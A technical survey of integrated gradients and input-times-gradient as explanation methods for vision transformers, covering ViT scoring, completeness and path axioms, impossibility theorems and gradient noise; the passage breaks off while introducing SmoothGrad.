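# Integrated gradients and input-times-gradient as comparison methods for explaining vision transformers

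## How a vision transformer scores an image and what an attribution map claims

Integrated gradients and input-times-gradient are two methods for explaining why an image classifier gave a picture a particular label. Each produces an attribution map, which assigns every pixel a number for how much it contributed to the score of a chosen class. Both use only the model's gradients, and both date from the years when image recognition was dominated by convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters. The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in 2020, works differently, but researchers who propose new explanation methods for it still include the two older methods in their results tables, mostly as baselines to outperform.

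The strength of the evidence in such a table depends on how the model computes a score from pixels and on which question the attribution map is used to answer.

### From pixels to a class score

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network other researchers had built to translate text, to images with as few changes as possible. Its ViT-Base model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels (ViT-B/16) is a convenient example, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters.

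A colour photograph of a zebra, 224 pixels on a side, consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. Software usually rescales these numbers before passing them to the model. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 attribution methods, subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation. Both values come from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes on which researchers commonly train and test such models. After this step, zero represents ImageNet's average colour instead of black, and black is about −2.1 in the red channel.

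The model cuts the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix $E$ turns into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. The two lengths happen to match at this model size; ViT-Large uses vectors of 1,024. The model places one more token, the class token, in front of the 196 patch tokens. It starts out identical for every image, and its final value is used to classify the image. The model then adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 tokens, because otherwise it would treat the patches as an unordered set.

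Twelve layers follow, all of the same build. If $z$ stands for the tokens entering a layer, the layer computes

$$z' = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')) + z'.$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only place where tokens exchange information. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, all of them short vectors. The model compares every query $q$ with every key $k$, and a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one for each token:

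$$A = \text{softmax}\left(q k^{\top} / \sqrt{D_h}\right),$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the query, 64 in this model. The token's new content is the average of all the values under those weights. ViT-B/16 does this 12 times in parallel in every layer, in separate "heads", so a single photograph generates 144 attention matrices of 197 by 197.

LN is LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales the numbers in each token to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. It expands the token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smooth function called GELU, and reduces the result back to 768. GELU pushes negative values towards zero and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged. The "$+\,z$" and "$+\,z'$" terms are residual connections, which add each step's input to its output.

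After the last layer the model discards the 196 patch tokens, so any information from the zebra's stripes that affects the output must already have reached the class token through attention. The model applies LayerNorm to the class token and multiplies the result by a learned matrix, which yields 1,000 class scores, or logits, one per class. A final softmax turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities $P_c$ that add up to one.

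### The gradient of a class score

The gradient of the class score with respect to a pixel is the slope at which the zebra logit rises or falls as one colour value of that pixel increases and everything else stays fixed. Suppose the slope for a pixel's red value is 0.01. One unit of rescaled red equals about 58 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so 58 more steps of red would add roughly 0.01 to the logit if the slope stayed the same over that distance, which it may well not. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) drew gradient maps for a large convolutional network and used the gradient as a linear approximation of the model. Near the image $I_0$, they wrote $S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at $I_0$. The approximation is good close to $I_0$ but may not hold further away.

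A single backward pass computes all 150,528 slopes by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the logit down to the pixels. In a ViT, a pixel can affect the score only through its own patch's token, and that token starts as a linear function of the patch. The 768 slopes inside a patch are therefore the gradient at the token multiplied by $E$, which is the same for every patch. This makes a pixel-level gradient map a grid of 196 tiles, each a different mixture of the same learned filters, so some of the fine texture in a tile comes from the filters rather than the zebra.

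It also matters whether one takes the slope of the logit or of the probability. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit. Their reason came from a neighbouring experiment, in which they generated an image to maximise a class: a probability can go up merely because the other classes' scores go down. The calculus makes the difference exact:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\,(1-P_c)\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \overline{\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}}\right),$$

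where the barred term averages the slopes of all the other classes, weighted by their probabilities. The probability's gradient thus measures evidence for "zebra" as against its likeliest rivals. It also shrinks as the model grows confident: the factor in front is 0.25 at a probability of one half and about 0.001 at 0.999.

In a plain gradient map, the shrinking doesn't change the order of the pixels, since every pixel gets the same factor. Integrated gradients averages slopes over a series of images leading up to the photograph, and the factor gives most weight to the images where the probability is intermediate. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and defined it for a function with outputs between 0 and 1, such as a probability. Many later implementations can also run it on logits. Two research groups could therefore get different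 maps from the same model and photograph only because one used probabilities and the other used logits.

### From 768 numbers to one

A gradient method returns three numbers per pixel, and a ViT patch contains 256 pixels. To draw a map, or to compare it with a method that only scores patches, someone has to boil 768 numbers down to one. There is no agreed way to do it, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented pixels, with attributions for red, green and blue:

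| Rule | Pixel A: +3, −2, −1 | Pixel B: +1, +1, +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 3 |
| Largest absolute value | 3 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 3 |
| Euclidean norm | 3.7 | 1.7 |

Under the sum, pixel A contributes nothing and B matters. Every other rule puts A ahead.

Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across the channels. Sundararajan and colleagues aggregated over the channels and, for retinal scans, kept the sign, showing positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. The rims of lesions came out positive and their interiors negative, which they interpreted as the network responding to boundaries. Absolute values would have marked the whole lesion as important. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) left absolute-value gradient maps out of its comparison because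 they cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

There is also a reasonable case for taking absolute values, which discards the sign. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which proposed averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image, reported that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. Its explanation was that a white ball on a dark background has a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background has a negative one, yet both are equally good evidence for "ball". The sign of a plain gradient shows which way to change the brightness to raise the score, and a reader who only wants to know where the evidence lies may not need it.

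The choice between signed and absolute values matters more when pixel values are summed over patches, because noise mostly cancels in a signed sum but accumulates in a sum of absolute values. Suppose the 256 pixel values in an empty patch are independent noise with standard deviation 1. Their signed sum will typically be within about 16 of zero, while the sum of their absolute values will be close to 204. Every other patch like it will also have an absolute sum near 204, so real evidence has to raise a patch's sum above that level to be visible.

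The sum is also the only rule in the table that satisfies completeness, the property that attributions add up to the change in score between a reference image and the photograph. To put 13 very different methods on one scale, Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values of every map and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. This discards completeness, which integrated gradients was designed to satisfy, so their benchmark tests only the spatial pattern of its maps.

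### Three questions for one map

People use attribution maps to answer at least three questions, which the literature often conflates. The first is about sensitivity, or how a small change to a pixel would affect the score. The second is about division, or how much of the score a pixel accounts for. The third is about location, or where in the image an object such as a zebra appears.

Ancona and colleagues distinguish sensitivity from division, which they call "local" and "global" attribution. In their example, a model predicts capital in ten years from two investments as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so any spare cash should go into the second investment. But if an investor holds 100,000 dollars of the first and 1,000 of the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000 (the paper misprints this as 1,000, but its total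 of 115,000 is right). This reverses the ranking given by the slopes, but both rankings are correct. Multiplying each slope by its input converts sensitivity to division, and in a linear model the conversion is exact.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that, under its definitions, no map can satisfy both completeness and the requirement for a local explanation. The proof relies on the fact that a linear model of $D$ inputs has $D+1$ parameters ($D$ weights and a constant), while a map has only $D$ numbers. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so it fails the requirement for a local explanation. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends that researchers compare the two kinds of map separately. Ranking a plain gradient against integrated gradients in a single column of a results table goes against that advice.

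A nonlinear score can be divided among its inputs in more than one way. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the score is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both start from zero. Integrated gradients credits the whole score of 1 to the input that equals 1, since that input sets the limit. The Shapley-Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is "somewhat subjective". Ancona and colleagues prove that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they study can predict the effect of removing every possible group of pixels. One number per pixel is too few to record how pixels work together, as they do in a zebra's stripe.

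Most readers look at a heatmap to find out where something is, which is the use that the mathematics supports least. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the steepest slopes to lie on the object. To test this, they used gradient maps to seed a colour-based segmentation and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where they got 46.4 percent of test images wrong against 29.9 percent for the winner. This was a decent result for a network trained without object outlines, so the gradient does carry information about location. But they needed the colour segmentation because a map might highlight only the most telling part of an object. Sometimes the evidence also lies outside the object. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' pictures, of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also marks the leaf. If the network used the leaf, the map is correct, but it will score lower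 on a test that compares it with the butterfly's outline.

The three families of methods in the ViT literature use different information from the model. Gradient methods need only the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. Attention methods use the attention weights from the forward pass, which are not specific to any class. Relevance methods start from the class score and pass it back through the layers, using a set rule for each kind of operation.

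### Two meanings of "baseline"

*Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based attribution, lists "attribution", "relevance", "importance", "contribution", "sensitivity" and "saliency" as words that authors use interchangeably. This is mostly harmless, but "baseline" is more confusing because it has two unrelated meanings that appear in the same paragraphs.

Sundararajan and colleagues use "baseline" to mean the input from which integrated gradients starts, ideally one with no signal, such as a black image. They also call it a "benchmark", which can confuse readers because in most of machine learning a baseline is an established method that a new one has to beat. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the word that way in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* when they compare their noise-reduction technique with older ones. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn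 (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, call integrated gradients a "state of the art baseline attribution method", which a newcomer could read either way. Nishankar and colleagues use the word for the starting image, the value that fills in deleted pixels and the score of a random map.

To keep the main senses apart, this report uses "reference image" for the starting image and "comparison method" for an established method in a results table.

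An attribution map divides up the score relative to a reference image, so the choice of reference is part of what the map claims. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that with a black reference, integrated gradients always gives black pixels exactly zero, because they do not differ from the reference. A black camera would therefore be missing from the map that explains its classification, as would the zebra's black stripes. Input-times-gradient has no explicit reference image, but multiplying by the input amounts to measuring from zero. On rescaled pixels, zero is ImageNet's average colour, a slightly warm grey, so the black stripes can receive attribution while pixels of that grey get none. A researcher who runs integrated gradients from black and input-times-gradient on rescaled pixels is therefore comparing two reference images as well as two methods.

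## From the plain gradient to integrated gradients, 2013 to 2017

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues published gradient maps and interpreted each pixel's slope like its weight in a linear model. They also interpreted the pixels with the steepest slopes as the ones that need to change least to affect the score most. They credit Baehrens and colleagues with an earlier version of the technique, for Bayesian classifiers. The 2013 maps are probably smoother than those from a single backward pass, since each averages the maps of ten cropped and mirrored copies of the photograph.

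The gradient alone measures only how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Even in a linear model, a pixel's contribution to the score is its gradient multiplied by its value.

### Input-times-gradient and the missing biases

Input-times-gradient carries that product over to deep networks. With $F$ for the class score and $x$ for the image, pixel $i$ receives

$$x_i \,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

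In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) described input-times-gradient as a first-order Taylor approximation, which uses the local slope to estimate how much the output would fall if the input were set to zero. They proposed DeepLIFT instead, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, and they used input-times-gradient as a comparison method. They also showed that input-times-gradient coincides with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation in networks with piecewise linear activations. The method may not have a single inventor, since Sundararajan and colleagues note that people who work with linear models routinely inspect the products of coefficients and feature values.

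For a linear model without a constant, $F(x) = w^{\top}x$, input-times-gradient is exact. The gradient is $w$ everywhere, the products $w_i x_i$ add up to the score, and setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the score by exactly $w_i x_i$. If the model has a constant $b$, the products add up to $F(x) - b$. Since $b$ is the score of an all-zero image, they still account for the whole difference in score between that image and $x$.

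In a deep network the constants are harder to dismiss. Take a network of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. For any given photograph each unit is either on or off, so close to that photograph the network behaves like a linear model with a constant:

$$F(x) = w(x)^{\top}x + b(x).$$

$w(x)$ is the gradient, and $b(x)$ is the sum of the biases of the units that are on, each multiplied by the weights between it and the output. The products add up to $F(x) - b(x)$. But $b(x)$ changes from image to image and in general differs from the score of the all-zero image. Consider $F(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ at the point (3, 1). The score is 1 there and 0 at (0, 0), so the products should add up to 1. The gradient is (1, −1) and the products are 3 and −1, which add up to 2. The total is too large by 1 because the method doesn't assign the bias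 of −1 to any input. If a ReLU network has no biases, $b(x)$ is zero and the products add up to the score at any depth.

The evidence in *Not Just A Black Box* is uneven. On photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, the paper shows that multiplying the gradient by the input gives a much cleaner picture than the gradient alone. But the gradient maps show absolute values and the input-times-gradient maps show only positive values, so the multiplication may not explain all of the difference. The other test used a network that had to recognise when the patterns GATA and CAGATG both occurred in artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. Shrikumar and colleagues had planted the patterns themselves, so they knew what a good map should mark. DeepLIFT marked both patterns, while input-times-gradient missed GATA.

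They blamed the zero gradients of inactive units. In their example, a two-input network outputs 0.5 on the reference input but 0.1 on the actual one, because a ReLU unit has switched off. The gradients for both inputs are then zero, so input-times-gradient is zero too. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, replaced this version of DeepLIFT with one that can treat positive and negative contributions separately.

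### Saturation and the path integral

Sundararajan and colleagues reduced the problem to one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the score is 1 and the gradient is 0, so input-times-gradient is 2 × 0 = 0. The input gets no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 caused the entire increase in the score. This problem is called saturation, and it occurs because the gradient measures only the slope at $x = 2$, where the function is already flat.

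Integrated gradients looks at the slope along the whole journey. It starts from a reference image $x'$, moves in a straight line to the image $x$, averages the gradient over the points on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each pixel has travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the one-variable example, with a reference value of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. In the two-input example, the unit switches on halfway between (0, 0) and (3, 1), so the average slopes are ½ and −½. Multiplying them by the distances of 3 and 1 gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5.

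| | $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ at 2 | $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-1)$ at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score from zero | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 and −1 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0 | 3 and −1, sum 2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | 1.5 and −0.5, sum 1 |

### The axioms, and why the attributions add up

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms, properties they thought any attribution method should have. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the image and the reference differ in a single feature and get different scores, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Gradients violate this axiom, as the saturated function shows.

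Another property is implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions, however they are wired. Gradients have this property because they depend only on the function, but DeepLIFT lacks it. For non-negative inputs, the two-input function above can be built in two ways: one network subtracts the 1 after applying a ReLU to $x_1$, and the other subtracts it before. At (3, 1), DeepLIFT's rules give 1.5 and −0.5 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other, while integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT's results differ because it multiplies ratios of finite changes layer by layer, and such ratios don't obey the chain rule once several inputs meet in one unit. (The formula in the 2017 paper has only one intermediate value, so its ratios do cancel correctly.) This flaw may matter less to someone who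 wants to explain the route a signal takes through a network, since networks with different wiring may then deserve different maps.

Completeness, the requirement that the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, follows from the chain rule. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the score at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path. Then

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

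Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$, and integrating the right side term by term gives $\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x)$. The attributions therefore sum to the difference in score between the input and the reference image. If the reference image scores close to zero, they sum to approximately the input's score.

Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that $F$ is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this doesn't guarantee that integrating $g'$ recovers the change in $g$. Cantor's staircase, for example, is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives zero. A path can also lie entirely where $F$ has no gradient. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient where the two inputs are equal, and they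 are equal at every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under the stricter conditions that the steepness of $F$ has an upper limit and that $F$ is differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

A ViT of the kind described above mostly avoids these difficulties because GELU and softmax are smooth, as is LayerNorm with the small constant that software adds to its denominator. Smoothness also helps keep the attributions stable. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that with ReLU or max units, a small change in the image can cause a disproportionately large change in the attributions. It also shows that if the gradient changes at a bounded rate, so do the attributions. The bound may still be large in a deep model.

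### Computing the integral

Nobody can solve the integral for a real network by hand, so the software replaces it with a sum over $m$ equally spaced images between the reference and the photograph:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass. With $m = 1$, the only image in the sum is the photograph itself, and if the reference is zero, the formula becomes input-times-gradient.

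Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral. For a highly nonlinear translation network, they used 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to roughly $F(x) - F(x')$ and taking more steps if they don't. On the saturated function, where the right answer is 1, one step gives 0, 20 steps give 0.9 and 100 steps give 0.98 (if the software counts the slope at the corner as zero, as it usually does). The check takes little compute and is worth running, but it covers only the total, so a map can pass even when it has errors on individual pixels that cancel out.

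### What the 2017 experiments measured

In the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues presented their image results as pictures. They ran integrated gradients from a black reference image on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and printed the maps beside those of input-times-gradient. They judged that integrated gradients better reflected the distinctive features of each image, citing a photograph of a fireboat on which the gradients concentrated on irrelevant features. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, they marked the visible lesions and confirmed that the attributions pointed to them.

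They report no score for this comparison. They did not count how often one map was better than the other across a large set of photographs, and they had no independent judges. They also did not test whether the top-ranked pixels from integrated gradients affect the output more than those from input-times-gradient. A map that looks more like the object may be more faithful to the network or only more pleasing to look at.

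"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients in 2017, justifies the method by axioms because it reports finding no empirical test that could separate a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the data. One test it considers is to delete the top-ranked pixels and measure the drop in the score, but the damaged image may look like nothing the network saw in training, and the score could fall for that reason alone. Another is to measure how much attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object, but the surroundings can be legitimate evidence. Papers on vision transformers later ranked integrated gradients by similar tests, using deletion and overlap with object outlines.

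Sundararajan and colleagues' most convincing result comes from a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. Integrated gradients gave several atoms identical attributions although their neighbours differed. When the researchers looked into the architecture, they found that it did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, so the network could not distinguish those atoms. The attributions had led to a correct claim about the model that someone could check independently. This is a single case, but none of the image examples provides evidence this strong.

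### How much the axioms fix

If axioms are to replace experiments, it matters how many methods satisfy them. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients was, in effect, the only practical choice. Their argument uses path methods, which generalise integrated gradients by allowing any route $\gamma$ from the reference to the image:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

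Different paths from the reference to the input can divide the same score differently. Let $F = x_1 x_2$, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The straight line gives ½ to each variable. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because $F$ stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to rise. Both divisions are complete, since each adds up to 1, the total change in $F$.

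The uniqueness claim combined two statements, and later work found faults in both. The first was that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and a second form of sensitivity, often called "dummy". Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted combination of two models are the same combination of their attributions, and dummy means that an input the model ignores gets zero. The second statement was that the straight line is the only path that treats symmetric inputs alike.

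The statement about path methods came from a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a joint project. As Lundstrom and colleagues observe, costs in that setting never fall when someone's demand rises, and nobody's share is negative. A class score can rise or fall as a pixel brightens, and attributions can be negative, so the theorem doesn't carry over. Their counterexample again uses $F = x_1 x_2$, now with the reference at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 0). The path runs from (0, 0) up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The step across gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1, and the step down gives $x_2$ an attribution of −1. The total is 0, which matches the change in the score. The method satisfies all four axioms, yet it gives $x_2$ a nonzero attribution even though $x_2$ has the same value at the start and at the end.

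To rule out such detours, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It forbids negative attributions when the score never falls along any route on which each input moves from its reference value to its final value without reversing direction. They use this axiom in place of implementation invariance, which their definition of an attribution method already includes, and prove that the permitted methods are averages over such routes. The proof covers smooth models and, with some conditions on the routes, networks with ReLU or max units. They leave open whether a method outside the path family can satisfy the original four axioms.

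Even the repaired theorem allows a large family of methods. One is the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over every order in which one could switch the inputs from their reference values to their final ones. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 factorial such orders, so integrated gradients takes far less computation, but both methods satisfy the axioms. To single out the straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed symmetry, which requires two inputs to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values in the reference and equal values in the image.

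This rules out the lopsided route in the product example, but Lerma and Lucas show that it doesn't force the path to be straight. The axiom applies only to inputs whose values match at both ends of the path, so a bright pixel and a dark one can change from a black reference at different rates without violating it. They construct a curved path that satisfies the axiom, but call it artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight one. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses the same freedom to adapt the path to the model and reduce noise. It includes a proof that symmetric inputs still get equal attributions if their values stay equal along the whole path.

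Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by adding affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when an input is converted to other units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. If every pixel is rescaled to run from 0 in the reference to 1 in the photograph, all pixels match at both ends. Symmetry then applies to every pair of pixels, so they must stay equal along the path, which makes it a straight line. Integrated gradients is therefore the only method left among those that follow a single steady path.

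The uniqueness result is sound in its corrected form, but how convincing it is depends on how much one values the added axiom, scale invariance. The axiom is natural for a table that mixes temperatures and incomes, but the pixels of a photograph already share one brightness scale. For them, it is less clear why a path must treat a pixel that changes a lot the same way as one that barely changes.

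### The impossibility theorem

A more damaging criticism concerns whether the axioms are useful, even if we accept them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) considered a user who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the model behaves near the current input. For example, the user might want to know whether a higher credit score would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether the watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis at all.

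They treat this as a statistical test between two hypotheses about the model, for instance "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". A test's specificity is the probability that it keeps the first hypothesis when that one is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it switches to the second when that one is true, each taken for the worst model in the class. For any method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, they prove

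$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which a coin toss also achieves. Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions. The theorem assumes that the reference lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second requirement.

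With a single input, completeness fixes the attribution at $F(x) - F(x')$, whatever the function does in between. Suppose three functions are all 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$. The first is the saturated function from before, which is flat at $x = 2$, and the second is the straight line $x/2$, which is still rising there. The third climbs to a value of 2 at $x = 1$ and then comes down, so it is falling at $x = 2$. Integrated gradients gives 1 for all three, so a user who sees only that number cannot tell whether a slightly larger $x$ would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The plain gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, ½ and −1 respectively, which distinguishes the three cases. Completeness lets integrated gradients handle saturation, but it also makes the method uninformative here. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in general that for small enough neighbourhoods the plain gradient can detect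 perfectly whether the output reacts to a feature, while no complete and linear method can be relied on to beat chance.

Since a worst case may be rare, they also computed an average. For models of the form $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution and the reference is suitably chosen, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope 25 to 50 percent of the time.

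They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three sets of small images, with ten networks per dataset and 20 examples for each. To establish the ground truth, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method, including the gradient, was close to chance. The image result is weak evidence against integrated gradients in particular. The test covered only single pixels, ten per image, while most people who look at a heatmap want to know about regions. The image models were also small convolutional networks, and a ViT might behave differently.

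Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly, many times. For a ten-pixel watermark, they calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations would detect a 1 percent effect on the output with over 90 percent sensitivity, if the model's steepness is limited. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and a single ViT patch has 768 features.

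Other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves one for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and contrasts it with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which it treats as a result about complex models. This understates the theorem's reach, because although the class of models must be rich, the counterexamples in it need only a few linear pieces. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its only premise is the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rank two features in opposite orders. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, but the models this paper analyses most closely are decision trees and a form of linear regression, and its result concerns differences between models, which is a separate problem from explaining a single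 model.

A good reply to Bilodeau and colleagues is that integrated gradients is meant to divide up the change in score from a reference to an image, which is a different question from theirs. All three functions in the example rise by 1 between 0 and 2, so 1 is the correct amount to credit in each case. Ancona and colleagues had already distinguished this kind of division from sensitivity. Another reply is that the theorem covers every model in a rich class, while training may rarely produce the problematic ones. Bilodeau and colleagues grant this possibility, but their experiments, at least on tabular data, suggest that training doesn't help much. The theorem also doesn't apply to replacing a pixel with its reference value, because it excludes neighbourhoods that reach that far.

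The reply is a better defense of the method than of how many people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2021, which used Shapley values to evaluate eligibility rules. Liu and colleagues took values close to zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for patients' survival. The theorem rules out that inference for both Shapley values and integrated gradients.

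## Saturation and noise on deep convolutional networks, 2017 to 2023

Integrated gradients solves the saturation problem for functions of one variable, but on deep convolutional networks its maps were still noisy, with bright pixels in places that meant nothing to a human viewer. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers traced this noise to several causes. The gradient can change erratically from one image to the next, and most of the integration path often passes through images where the score no longer changes.

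### Why the gradient looks like noise

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied a network small enough to plot, with one input, one output, random weights and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed the slope of its output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar slopes when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the slope at one input could not be predicted from the slope at the one before, an effect they called shattering.

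The explanation comes down to counting. In a ReLU network the gradient is a sum over all the routes from input to output. Each route contributes the product of the weights along it, provided that every unit on the route is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that a typical input switches on half the units in each layer, and that two typical inputs have a quarter of the units on in common. Over $L$ layers, a single input then opens a fraction $2^{-L}$ of the routes, while only a fraction $4^{-L}$ is open for both inputs. With random weights, different routes are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the two gradients is

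$$\frac{4^{-L}}{2^{-L}} = 2^{-L}.$$

At ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001. Residual connections slow the decay to $(3/4)^L$, or about 0.06 at ten layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of images, slows it much further, to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a 100-layer network with both features, the theory gives a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies each layer's contribution by 0.1 before adding it to the layer's input.

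Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. As the networks got deeper, the gradients for different photographs came to resemble white noise, and this happened much faster without residual connections.

Their theory covers networks before training, and they expected shattering to decrease as a network learns. It also describes how gradients differ between inputs, whereas a speckled map varies from pixel to pixel within a single input. The theory gives a reason to expect noisy maps, but it doesn't prove that the specks in a trained classifier's map are meaningless.

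*SmoothGrad* provided some evidence of gradient noise in a trained network, Inception v3. It tracked the gradient at one pixel while adding imperceptible noise to a photograph. The network classified every version correctly, yet the gradient's red, green and blue components varied widely, even relative to the largest gradient value anywhere in the image. A gradient map that changes this much between two indistinguishable photographs can't be a good guide to what the network responds to in either.

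The proposed remedy was to average the maps $M_c$ of $n$ noisy copies of the photograph:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

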